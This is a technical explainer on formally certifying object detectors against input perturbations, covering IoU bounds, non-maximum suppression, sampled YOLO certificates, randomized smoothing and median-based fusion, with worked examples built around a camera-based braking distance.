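Researchers have certified small object detectors without most of their post-processing, and full-size detectors with their post-processing included. But the full-size results hold only for random noise, not for the worst change an attacker could choose.

In an object detector, a neural network first proposes a fixed number of boxes, however many objects the image contains. One version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, proposes 25,200. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence score and a probability for every class of object. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so ordinary code then removes the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS).

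To compare two boxes, the code computes their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. With typical thresholds, NMS works like this:

1. Drop every box with a confidence below 0.25.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest confidence.
3. Discard every other box of the same class whose IoU with it is at least 0.45.
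4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the boxes that are left.

A proof can describe the result of these steps with a few rules instead of following them one by one, as Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) do in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. The most useful rule is that if the code discards a sufficiently confident box, it has kept another box of the same class that is at least as confident and overlaps the discarded one by at least 0.45.

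### Two boxes on one vehicle

Suppose the vehicle's true box spans pixel columns 300 to 340, and the detector proposes box A from 300 to 336 and box B from 300 to 322. All three boxes have the same top and bottom edges. The IoU with the true box is 36/40 = 0.90 for A and 22/40 = 0.55 for B. The IoU of A and B with each other is 22/36 ≈ 0.61, so NMS keeps only one of them.

Box A has a confidence of 0.80 and box B has 0.72. If a certificate allows each score to move by 0.05, A's score lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and B's between 0.67 and 0.77. The lead of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.10 needed to fix the ranking, so either box may survive. If the system requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, the result is still safe, because both boxes meet that threshold. If it requires 0.7, we can't certify the result, because B might survive and its IoU is below 0.7.

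The two boxes also give very different distances. A is 36 pixels wide, which gives 40 metres, and B is 22 pixels wide, which gives 65 metres. Any box with an IoU of at least t with the true box is between 40t and 40/t pixels wide, which puts the distance between 36t and 36/t metres. A certified IoU of 0.5 therefore allows any distance from 18 to 72 metres. A certified IoU of 0.7 allows 25.2 to 51.4 metres, which is just enough to certify that the car won't brake at the 25-metre threshold.

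With more boxes, a small change in a score can also change how many objects the code reports. Suppose a third box, C, overlaps B heavily but barely overlaps A. If B has the highest confidence, the code removes A and C and reports one vehicle. If A has the highest confidence, the code removes only B and reports two vehicles.

### Intervals through the overlap formula

The earliest proofs for detectors covered only the IoU and left out this competition. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presented a method later called VerifIoU. A network verifier first computes a range for each of the four edges of the predicted box. VerifIoU then finds the lowest IoU that these ranges allow between the predicted box and the true box.

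The obvious way to do this is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula. In the camera example, the left edge lies between 296 and 304 and the right edge between 336 and 344. The predicted box is therefore 32 to 48 pixels wide and shares 32 to 40 pixels of width with the true box. The combined width of the two boxes is the true width of 40 plus the predicted width minus the shared width, so it ranges from 32 to 56. Dividing the smallest shared width by the largest combined width gives a lower bound of 32/56 ≈ 0.57. The upper bound is 40/32 = 1.25, although an IoU cannot exceed 1.

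The lower bound is too low because it combines a shared width of 32, which requires both edges to move inwards, with a predicted width of 48, which requires both to move outwards. VerifIoU avoids this by treating the IoU formula as a whole. The IoU rises when an edge moves towards its true position and falls when it moves away, wherever the other edges are, so the lowest value occurs with every edge at one end of its range. The camera's two edges have four such combinations, with IoUs of 0.80, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83. The exact lower bound is therefore 0.80, so the exact method proves that the IoU is at least 0.7, while the operation-by-operation method cannot.

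Cohen and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The table gives the share of boxes they certified to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 under independent noise on every pixel:

| Largest noise per pixel | Exact bounds | Operation by operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% |

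If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Both columns use linear relaxation for the network. When Cohen and colleagues used plain intervals for the network instead, they could not certify a single box with either method, so exact bounds on the IoU can't make up for loose bounds on the box's edges. Computing the IoU bounds took negligible time compared with analysing the network.

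The certified IoU was worst when the aircraft was far from the runway. Small objects are more sensitive because IoU measures errors relative to the object's size. For the camera, if the box edges move by 4 pixels, the guaranteed minimum IoU is 0.80 for a vehicle 40 pixels wide, but only 0.2 for one 10 pixels wide.

The runway network outputs a single box, so there is nothing to suppress. The paper's general theory allows several candidates, but it assumes that the same candidate always has the highest confidence. That assumption rules out the problem in the example with A and B. Cohen and colleagues left NMS for future work.

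Cohen and colleagues also sketched how to combine their result with the keypoint verification of Kouvaros and colleagues, a combination they call naive. In the aircraft system they had in mind, the detector finds the runway, the code crops the image around the box, and another network finds the runway's corners in the crop. If the detector tolerates noise of 0.0002 and the corner network tolerates 0.00000001, they take the smaller number for the whole system. But when the box moves, the crop moves too, and this can change the corner network's input far more than the noise does. A certificate for noise on one fixed crop doesn't cover that change.

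### Overlap as part of the network

*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) writes the IoU calculation as extra network layers, so that an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, can check the network and the overlap together. The IoU is above a threshold t exactly when the shared area minus t times the combined area is positive, so the paper checks the sign of that difference to avoid a division.

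Matching several detections with several true objects requires a yes-or-no variable for each pair. Raviv and colleagues replace the variable's jump from 0 to 1 with a steep but smooth curve, and note that this makes the check incomplete. In addition, a proof would apply only to the curve, not the actual jump.

They first tried a medium-sized YOLOv5 network without the extra layers, on images shrunk to 64 × 48 pixels. Every attempt ended in a counterexample or a time-out. In one counterexample, noise of up to 0.01 per pixel left the detected object in the image but moved its box so far that the IoU fell below 0.5. With the extra layers, they obtained guarantees for the small digit and runway networks of Cohen and colleagues at a noise level of 0.0001, but the verifier found counterexamples at 0.01. According to Liu and colleagues, neither this method nor VerifIoU covers NMS.

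### Certifying every box that could win

*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the choice between boxes in images with a single object, where the post-processing only has to pick the box with the highest confidence. The verifier first finds the highest lower bound on any box's confidence. Any box whose upper bound exceeds that value could be picked. The verifier certifies the image if all of these boxes have the right class and overlap enough with the true box. For A and B, this gives the same answer as before, safe at 0.5 and unknown at 0.7.

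The verified networks output corrections to the centre and size of preset boxes, and a formula converts these into edges. Suppose the centre of the camera's box lies between 318 and 322 and its width between 36 and 44 pixels. Converting these limits into a separate range for each edge gives exactly the camera's certificate, 296 to 304 and 336 to 344, for which the lowest IoU is 0.80. But these edge ranges allow a width of 32 or 48, which the network can't produce. With the original limits on centre and width, the lowest IoU is 0.90.

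Brückner and colleagues keep these joint limits by rewriting them as conditions on the sums and differences of the edges. They prove that the highest and lowest IoU each occur at one of 169 points, so the program only needs to check those.

They tested versions of three well-known detectors, SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on 50 images each. The largest network had about 11 million parameters. The table shows how many images they certified against changes in brightness:

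| Detector | Change up to 0.1 | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| YOLOv3 (128 × 128 images) | 50 | 42 | 40 |

For almost all the other images, the verifier found that the detector could fail. Only three cases in the table timed out. At a change of 0.1, the verifier took an average of 24 seconds for YOLOv2 and about 12 minutes for SSD.

These changes are much larger than the noise in the VerifIoU tests but much easier to analyse. A single number controls the brightness of the whole image, while independent noise on a 128 × 128 colour image involves 49,152 numbers. The other main tests, with contrast and motion blur, also changed pixels together rather than independently. To make the proofs manageable, Brückner and colleagues trained the SSD and YOLOv3 models with layers that average neighbouring values instead of picking the largest,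 and the proofs apply to these modified networks.

The tighter bounds helped less than in the runway test. They were more than 50% narrower than those from VerifIoU's method, so the verifier could skip many branches of its search. But each bound took longer to compute, and overall performance was similar.

The method is sound and, with branching, complete, but only for one object per image. Brückner and colleagues leave handling several objects per image and the full interactions of NMS for future work.

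### The full YOLO pipeline

Liu and colleagues include NMS and use unmodified YOLO networks of practical size. By their estimate, even basic bound propagation through such a network could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they use sampling to estimate the range of its outputs. They check that an object doesn't disappear, meaning that after NMS at least one box has the right class and enough overlap with the true box.

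The method begins by adding random noise to the image 30,000 times and recording how far each output number moves from its original value. The largest movements define a box-shaped range around the original output. The program then draws another 5,000 noisy images and stretches the whole range by a single factor until it contains their outputs too. If α is the share of random images whose outputs may fall outside the range, and β is the chance that this claim is wrong, the number of images needed for the stretching is

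N ≥ (2/α) × [ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)] + 2.

With α and β both at 0.0099, about 2,000 new images are enough, because the program uses them to fit only one number, the stretching factor. By the same theory, fitting a separate bound for each of the 25,200 boxes would take more than 11 million images, even for a weaker guarantee of 98%.

The program then checks NMS formally for every output in the range, including outputs that no sampled image produced. It looks for a "safe set" of boxes. A box belongs to this set if it meets two conditions throughout the range:

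- It has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box.
- Any box that could suppress it also has enough overlap with the true box.

If the safe set contains at least one box, the object can't disappear, because NMS keeps either the safe box or a box that suppressed it, and that box is good enough too. The proof doesn't depend on the order in which the code processes the boxes.

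In the example, A is safe at a required overlap of 0.5, because B is the only box that could suppress it and B's overlap is 0.55. At 0.7, B's overlap is too low, so B isn't safe, and neither is A, because B could suppress it. The safe set is then empty. This doesn't prove that the object can disappear, since different boxes might cover it for different outputs even though no single box is safe throughout the range.

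The definition handles A and B correctly, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix would not, because it compares each box that certainly has the right class only with boxes whose class is uncertain. If A and B are both certainly cars, it never checks whether B could suppress A. The code used in the experiments may differ from this pseudocode.

If the check finds an output that would make the object disappear, the program must determine whether the network can produce it. It estimates the distance from this output to the nearest one the network can produce. If the distance is large enough, it removes a ball of that radius around the output from the range and repeats the check.

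In a space with so many dimensions, even a reachable output can be far from every sampled output, so the distance to the nearest sample would be a poor estimate. The program therefore measures how far apart the network's outputs typically are and reduces the estimate accordingly. This step also relies on sampling, so each round weakens the guarantee slightly. Liu and colleagues used one round, which raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and the noise.

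The whole procedure uses 37,000 noisy images per object. If it returns "safe", with at least 98% confidence, the object stays detected for at least 98% of random perturbations.

Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 images, containing 527 objects, from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos. They changed each pixel value by up to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two brightness levels. Run times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds across the models, on a server with eight graphics processors. The formal check of NMS took 4.9 seconds per object on average.

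The certificates were tested on another million random perturbations for each object. At a required overlap of 0.5, the method certified between 85.2% and 97.3% of the objects that were robust in this test, and up to 3.0% of those that were not. For the largest YOLO11 model and the smaller noise, these rates imply about 374 certified objects, of which 4 failed the test. These failures don't necessarily contradict the guarantee, because it allows an object to disappear in up to 2% of perturbations and a test with a million perturbations can find much rarer failures.

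### What the 98% leaves out

The guarantee covers random perturbations from a distribution the user chooses. In the main tests, the noise was uniform and independent for each pixel value. The effects of such noise largely cancel, as with the random corners of Luo and colleagues' keypoint box, so the noise almost never comes close to the worst case.

For example, a function that adds up the 1,228,800 pixel values of a 640 × 640 colour image can change by up to 1,228,800ε if each value can change by up to ε. With independent uniform noise in the same range, the standard deviation of the change is only 640ε, so the worst case is 1,920 times as large. Raising every pixel value by ε is allowed and produces this worst case, but random noise will practically never produce it. The brightness proofs of Brückner and colleagues cover such uniform changes, though for smaller networks and one object at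 a time.

In the YOLO paper, Liu and colleagues compared their certified lower bound on the IoU with the IoU under attack, using a gradient-based search for harmful noise. The average difference was between 0.39 and 0.53, but they report only its size, not its direction. For an alternative method that also uses random samples, the difference was 0.47 to 0.62, and they conclude that their own bounds are tighter.

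The certified bounds almost certainly lie above the attack's results. If they held for every allowed image, they would lie below those results, and the difference would measure how loose they are. The alternative method takes the lowest IoU it finds among a million random images. This value could lie about half a point below the attack's only if random noise did far more damage than a targeted attack. A chart in the appendix also labels the difference as the certified value minus the attack's value, and its numbers are positive.

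The attack therefore pushes the IoU below the certified "lower bound" by 0.4 to 0.5 on average. An object with a certified IoU of 0.8 could end up at about 0.3 under attack, which would count as a disappearance. The bounds of Liu and colleagues are lower than the alternative method's, and so closer to the attack's results, but they are still much too high to protect against an attacker.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, and Liu and colleagues say in the appendix that they are concerned with realistic disturbances such as sensor noise. Brückner and colleagues call the certificates unsound, which is correct if a certificate must hold for every allowed input. For small networks, Liu and colleagues also describe a sound way to exclude unreachable outputs.

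A detector certified not to lose an object can still report objects that aren't there. Liu and colleagues show that changing only the analysis of NMS is enough to check for such false detections. They tried this on ten images with three kinds of random noise, and none of the certificates failed.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) applies conformal prediction, the calibration method that Yang and Pavone used for keypoints, to object detectors. Its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's changes to an image either.

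### Keeping all the boxes

An engineer can also replace NMS with a rule that is easier to reason about. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) does this for PIXOR, a detector that finds vehicles in laser scans and draws boxes around them in a top-down view. The final box is meant to always contain the whole vehicle, so that a planner that avoids the box also avoids the vehicle.

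Cheng first derives how much to enlarge a predicted box so that it contains the true one, given limits on the errors in its position, size and angle. Ordinary NMS can break this guarantee because it discards the enlarged box if a neighbouring box has a higher confidence and overlaps it heavily, and the neighbouring box may not contain the whole vehicle.

Cheng's replacement, non-max-inclusion, also starts by taking the most confident box and finding the others that overlap it heavily. It then returns a box that encloses the whole group instead of discarding the overlapping boxes. It repeats this with the remaining boxes. Every original box above the confidence threshold ends up inside a final box, so if one of those original boxes contains the vehicle, a final box does too, whatever the order of the scores. In the example, the rule returns an enclosing box from 300 to 336 whether A or B has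 the higher confidence.

The guarantee is only that the final box contains the vehicle. It doesn't limit how far the box can move, because a small change can add a box to a group or remove one, which makes the enclosing box jump. The confidence threshold still needs a margin, since a box whose confidence falls below it contributes nothing.

The network's part of the guarantee is also narrow, applying only to training examples on which the network's errors stay within set tolerances. Cheng extends it to small disturbances, but limits their size at values inside the network, a few layers before the output, and not in the laser scan itself.

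The drawback is larger boxes. PIXOR makes a prediction for every square of 0.4 × 0.4 metres, so up to 20 boxes can cover one vehicle. In Cheng's initial tests, enclosing them could require a box 60% wider and 30% longer, which roughly doubles its area. Part of this increase may come from the prototype, which Cheng admits is not optimal. At each step, it makes the box 10% wider and 5% longer, until all the predicted boxes fit inside, and five steps give almost exactly these figures.

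Larger boxes can make a car brake unnecessarily. If the camera's box were 60% too wide, the vehicle at 36 metres would appear 64 pixels wide, and the estimated distance would fall to 22.5 metres. The car would then brake even with the 25-metre threshold. Cheng reduces this risk by using the new rule only in a critical area near the car and ordinary NMS elsewhere. He treats missed vehicles there as a safety problem and false detections as a performance problem, but notes that needless braking in driver-assistance systems can cause a rear-end collision.

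*Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) replaces the fixed rules of NMS with a learned filter to improve accuracy, because fixed thresholds often remove valid detections or keep false ones. A safe-set proof would not automatically apply to the learned filter, since it relies on the rule that NMS discards a confident box only if it keeps an overlapping box that is at least as confident. An engineer would have to prove a similar property of the learned filter or verify the filter and detector together.

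## Can the whole pipeline be certified without analysing its steps?

A pipeline can be certified without analysing its steps if the system runs it on many noisy copies of the input and uses a summary of the results. Researchers call this randomized smoothing. The proof relies only on the outputs of those runs, so it works even when the pipeline includes a hard threshold, non-maximum suppression or a learned filter that nobody knows how to analyse. The certificate applies to the smoothed pipeline, not the original one.

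For a classifier, the usual summary is a majority vote among the noisy runs. A pipeline with a numerical output needs a different summary, such as the average or the median.

### The median of many noisy runs

Let F be the whole pipeline, from image to distance. To smooth it, we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run F, and repeat. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed reporting the median of the results and proved a limit on how far the median can move under any change to the image of size at most ε. Size now means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

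The proof starts with a yes-or-no property of the output, such as "the distance is at most 38 metres". Suppose this property holds with probability p when we add noise to the image x. For any image x′ within ε of x, the probability then lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two identical clouds whose centres are at most ε apart. The probability falls the most if the property fails everywhere beyond a plane at right angles to the shift from x to x′. With p = 84%, that plane lies a distance σ from x. A shift of σ towards it puts x′ on the plane, and the probability drops to 50%.

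The limit on the median follows directly. Let t be the Φ(ε/σ) percentile of the outputs at x, so that an output at x is at most t with probability at least Φ(ε/σ). At x′ this probability is still at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 50%, so the median at x′ is at most t. The same argument shows that the median at x′ is at least the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the outputs at x. For ε = σ, the lower and upper limits are about the 16th and 84th percentiles.

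Suppose 25 noisy runs of the camera's pipeline give these distances in metres, in order:

31.3, 32.7, 33.5, 34.3, 34.3, 35.1, 35.1, 35.1, 35.1, 36.0, 36.0, 36.0, 36.0, 36.0, 36.0, 36.9, 36.9, 36.9, 36.9, 37.9, 37.9, 37.9, 40.0, 41.1, 144.0

In the last run, the model lost most of the vehicle and output a width of 10 pixels. The median is 36 metres. If we treat the 25 values as the full distribution, we can read the limits straight from the list:

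| Size of the change | Percentiles | Range for the new median |
|---|---|---|
| ε = σ/2 | 31st and 69th | 35.1 to 36.9 m |
| ε = σ | 16th and 84th | 34.3 to 37.9 m |
| ε = 2σ | 2nd and 98th | 31.3 to 144 m |

But 25 runs are only a sample, and the true percentiles may lie further out, so we read the limits from values nearer the ends of the list. When ε = σ, the smallest value is 31.3 metres. This is a valid lower limit with 98.7% confidence, because it fails only if all 25 runs landed above the true 16th percentile. It certifies the decision not to brake if the threshold is 25 metres, but not if it is 32 metres. The largest value, 144 metres, is an upper limit with the same confidence, but it is too high to be useful. With 2,000 runs and 99.999% confidence for each limit, we could use roughly the 12th and 88th percentiles of the sample.

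The limit applies to the exact median over all possible noise, but a system can only compute the median of a finite number of runs. That sample median has its own sampling error on the altered image.

The median is a better summary than the average because the one bad run raises the average to 40.4 metres but barely affects the median. The general bound for an average also depends on the range of possible outputs. If the code limits distances to between 0 and 200 metres, the bound for ε = σ allows the average to move between about 7 and 113 metres. If the outputs have no known range, the bound gives no limit.

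### Smoothing an object detector

Chiang and colleagues used the median to build the first certified defence for object detectors, four years before the interval proofs for overlap. They ran non-maximum suppression in every noisy run and smoothed the final boxes, so nobody has to analyse which box could suppress which.

Boxes are hard to match across runs because the length and order of a detector's list can change with the noise, while taking the median requires the same quantity from every run. Chiang and colleagues put the boxes into bins by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid over the image. They then sorted each bin by location and filled the empty places with infinity. This let them compare the first "car" in the top-left bin of one run with the first "car" in that bin of every other run.

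This can go wrong when a box appears in only some of the runs, because it pushes later boxes in its bin down the list. Other bins aren't affected, so a dog that appears in half the runs doesn't change the certificate for a car.

For each box, the median of each edge coordinate was taken separately, and the label was treated as a fifth number, which is certified only if its upper and lower limits agree. Taking the medians separately can produce a box that no run returned, with the left edge from one run and the right edge from another. A box counted as certified if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5 for every position of its edges within their limits.

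The test used 5,000 COCO images with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 runs per image. A denoising network cleaned each noisy copy before the detector saw it. The scores are average precision (AP), which rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. Certified AP is a lower limit on that score under any allowed change.

| Detector | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
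| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's score by a third even without an attack, and its certified AP was very low. Certified AP depended heavily on how boxes were matched, and was only 1.24% with no bins and boxes sorted by confidence. Without the denoiser, it was 0.44% even with the best matching.

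An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered the share of objects the detector found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues think the certificate is probably quite loose. The attack may also have been weak, because it estimated its search direction from just five noisy copies at each step.

The certificate covers every change of the allowed size, including the worst one an attacker could find, whereas the sampled guarantee for the full YOLO pipeline covers only random noise. But the allowed size is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of Euclidean length 0.36 could shift a single pixel value by 92 of 255 brightness levels, or every value in a 640 × 640 colour image by about a twelfth of a level.

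### Outputs without an order

A median requires outputs that can be ordered, so it doesn't work for images or sets. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance d between any two outputs. Its smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

Let c be this centre for the image x. Suppose a ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every allowed image x′. The new centre c′ then satisfies

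d(c, c′) ≤ 2R.

This follows from comparing the ball around c with the smallest ball around c′ that contains at least half of the outputs at x′. The two balls must share some output y, because their probabilities add up to more than 100%. The second ball's radius is at most R, since the ball around c already contains more than half of the outputs. So c and c′ are each within distance R of y.

The probability rule from the median proof gives R. For ε = σ, a ball that contains slightly more than 84% of the outputs at x still contains more than half of them at x′. In the list of distances, the centre is 36 metres and a ball of radius 4 metres contains 22 of the 25 values (88%). If we ignore sampling error, the new centre lies between 28 and 44 metres. The median bound was much tighter, at 34.3 to 37.9 metres, so center smoothing makes most sense for outputs that have no order.

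Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for a general distance. Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to all the others. The ball around it may be twice as large as the smallest one, so the limit grows from 2R to 3R. Some useful distances also break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A common measure of how different two images look to people breaks it by up to a factor of 2, which raises the limit to 10R.

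Kumar and Goldstein tested a face detector, an image generator and networks that reconstruct images, with 50 inputs for each setting. For the face detector, with ε = 2σ and ε up to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed that the box for an altered photo would overlap the original box by at least 80%. The smoothed detector's boxes were almost the same as the unsmoothed detector's. By default, Kumar and Goldstein used 10,000 runs to compute the smoothed output and a million to certify it with 99% confidence, though the face detector needed only 5,000 and 10,000. Each input took one to three minutes.

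If the camera used such a box, an overlap of 0.8 with a box 40 pixels wide would still allow distances from 28.8 to 45 metres. Smoothing the distance itself, after the last step of the code, would be better.

### Guarantees that survive later steps

Some guarantees pass through later code unchanged. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used one that comes from the protection of personal data. They added a layer of random noise to a network, so that its output A(x) is random. For every allowed x′ and every set S of outputs, their condition is

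P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ eᵃ P(A(x′) ∈ S) + b,

where a and b are small numbers that depend on the noise. The distribution of outputs therefore changes only a little when the image does.

Let g be any function applied to the output A(x). Then g(A(x)) is in a set T exactly when A(x) is in the set of values that g maps into T. The condition already covers that set, so it holds for g(A(x)) with the same a and b. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy. It doesn't require g to have a Lipschitz constant, so g can have jumps.

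The first section's example of a distributional bound works the same way. If the chance of a width under 32 pixels rises from 1% to at most 3%, then the chance of a distance over 45 metres also rises from 1% to at most 3%, because these are the same event. But a limit of 8 pixels on the change in width must be converted to a limit of 9 metres on the change in distance, and if the post-processing applies a threshold, the pixel limit may give no useful limit on the final output.

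Lecuyer and colleagues state one condition, that the later computation must not read x again. A network with a connection that carries the raw image past the noise layer would violate this condition, as would post-processing code that crops the original photo.

The property also applies only while the output is still random. Once the system replaces the noisy outputs with a single number, certifying the later code requires an ordinary margin or Lipschitz argument. Averaging before the later code runs can also change the result. For example, widths of 30 and 60 pixels average 45, which gives a distance of 32 metres, but converting each width first gives 48 and 24 metres, which average 36. The median avoids this problem for the camera's division because distance always falls as width grows, so with an odd number of runs the median width gives exactly the median distance. This isn't guaranteed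 for more complicated code, so it is safest to summarise the outputs at the very end.

### Newer certificates for numerical outputs

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose a range of acceptable outputs and a probability P with which the output must stay in it. If a noisy run lands in the range with probability p, it still does so with probability at least P for every change up to

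ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If the camera's estimate must stay between 32 and 40 metres, 22 of the 25 runs (88%) are acceptable. With P = 80%, the formula allows changes of up to a third of σ, again ignoring sampling error.

That result applies to a single noisy run. For the average of many runs, RS-Reg needs outputs with a known range, and its main theorem holds only as the number of runs grows without limit. For a finite number, the user has to accept a wider range of outputs. In a test that located a camera from photos of a large courtyard, the tolerance grew from 5 metres to 15. Averaging made the estimates more accurate, but the certificates covered smaller input changes than those for a single noisy run.

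*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, a follow-up by Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, removes both assumptions by discarding a share α of the results at each end before averaging. Suppose each run is acceptable with probability 90%. Without trimming, a single extreme value could spoil the average, so the average of 50 runs is guaranteed to be acceptable with a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Discarding 20% at each end raises this to 99%, because the average is then safe with up to 10 bad runs. The guarantee applies to the finite average that a system would actually compute.

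On three outdoor scenes, the trimmed average had a lower certified error than the original model, without a wider tolerance. However, the acceptance probabilities came from 100 runs per image at 75% confidence, which is low for a safety claim.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, point out that these methods record only whether each output is acceptable. Their certificate also uses the variance C of the noisy outputs and the steepness G of the smoothed average at the current input. A change of size ε moves the average by at most

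√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG.

Suppose the noisy distances have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the average is locally flat, so that G = 0. A change of σ/2 can then move the average by at most 0.37 metres. The variance alone would give a limit of 1.07 metres. But outliers loosen the bound here too, since the single reading of 144 metres raises the standard deviation of the camera's list from about 2 metres to about 22.

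The certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction, which is the one the system uses. The earlier methods centre theirs on the original model's prediction. Zhang and Frank compared a version that also uses the known range of outputs with α-smoothing, on 100 images for each task:

| Task | Tolerance | Average certified ε, α-smoothing | Average certified ε, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 10° | 0.120 | 0.210 |
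| Age from a photo of a face | 6 years | 0.817 | 2.152 |

The comparison isn't quite exact, because both methods used 90% but for different quantities. For α-smoothing it is the probability of an acceptable output, and for the new method it is the confidence in the estimates of C and G.

Those confidence limits are also approximate. Zhang and Frank found them accurate with at least 10,000 runs, but they used 5,000 for the ages. In a separate check on the digits, an attack broke 2 of 100 certificates by finding a harmful change smaller than the certified size. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error, which their confidence level allows for.

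### When the noisy runs disagree

A single summary can mislead if the runs fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of the camera's runs measure a car at 20 metres and the other half a truck at 60. The average is 40 metres, where there is no vehicle. The median is an actual reading, but a small change could switch it from one vehicle to the other.

In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) sort the noisy outputs into clusters and compute a trimmed average within each. The smoothed prediction is a random choice among these averages, weighted by cluster size. Their certificate gives a minimum probability that this prediction lies in one of several boxes, one per cluster.

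Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether an oncoming driver will wait or turn left across the road. A simple rule let the car proceed if the predicted chance of waiting was above 95%. They called a decision risky if the recorded driver had turned. Across 200 cases, 7.5% of decisions were risky with plain averaging, 16.5% with trimmed averages and 2.5% with clusters. Trimming probably did worst because it removes the less common outcome as if it were an error, which makes the prediction look more certain than it is. These rates come from recorded drives and not from the certificates, which become weaker as the number of clusters grows.

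### What smoothing costs

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls running time the method's main weakness. It gives 100,000 runs per input as standard for classifiers, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even the 2,000 runs per input used by Chiang and colleagues would mean 60,000 runs per second for a camera with 30 frames per second. A system that needs only a prediction can use fewer runs, but then it has no certificate for the new frame.

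The shape of the allowed changes is another limitation. Certification with ordinary Gaussian noise covers changes up to a given Euclidean length, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes, though researchers have worked on other shapes. Converting this length, ε, into a limit on the change in each pixel value divides it by the square root of the number of values. For the 480 × 854 colour photos in the courtyard test, the divisor is about 1,100, so a certified length of 0.1 allows each value to change by only about a fortieth of a brightness level.

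Smoothing also covers only the inputs that receive noise, so the certificate gives no limit if a radar reading or a stored velocity changes.

The most basic objection is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed pipeline, which outputs the median of 2,000 noisy runs. If the car runs the original pipeline once per frame, the certificate doesn't cover it. Engineers can solve this by deploying the smoothed pipeline instead. The method from Chiang and colleagues wraps around an existing detector, so the detector doesn't need retraining.

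Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the wrapper affects ordinary performance. The face detector's performance barely dropped, while YOLOv3 lost a third of its average precision. Figueiredo and colleagues add that smoothing is unsuitable when the output must match the original model's, as in a physics simulation.

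## Can post-processing make the system more robust than its model?

Post-processing can make a system more robust if it combines several results and the perturbation can reach only some of them. Suppose five cameras estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead as 35, 35.5, 36, 36.5 and 37 metres, and the code takes the median. If an attacker makes the last two cameras report 5 metres, the median falls only from 36 to 35 metres. The average would fall to 23.3 metres, which would trigger the brakes even with the 25-metre threshold.

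Of any five numbers, at least three are no larger than the median and at least three are no smaller. If at most two of the five estimates are corrupted, each of these groups contains at least one genuine estimate, so the median stays within the range of the genuine estimates, whatever the corrupted values are. An attacker who controls three cameras can set the median to any value.

For a majority vote, moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The winner is safe if its lead exceeds twice the number of votes that can flip. A 6–3 vote survives one flip but not two. (Error-correcting codes apply the same idea to strings of bits.)

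### One image for all five models

These guarantees assume that the perturbation reaches only a limited number of inputs. This is plausible for a fault that affects one camera at a time. The crop-damage system was protected in a similar way when its second model received a clean photo. But if all five models receive the same image, a change to that image can alter all five outputs. If each estimate can then move by 4 metres, the median can also move by 4 metres.

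When the models share an image, we have to prove the limit on how many can go wrong instead of assuming it. If a verifier shows that three of the five models stay between 34 and 38 metres for every allowed image, the median also stays in that range, whatever the other two output. This only helps if enough models have their own certificates. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which adding models without further knowledge improved certified robustness only marginally.

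### Sensors and rules

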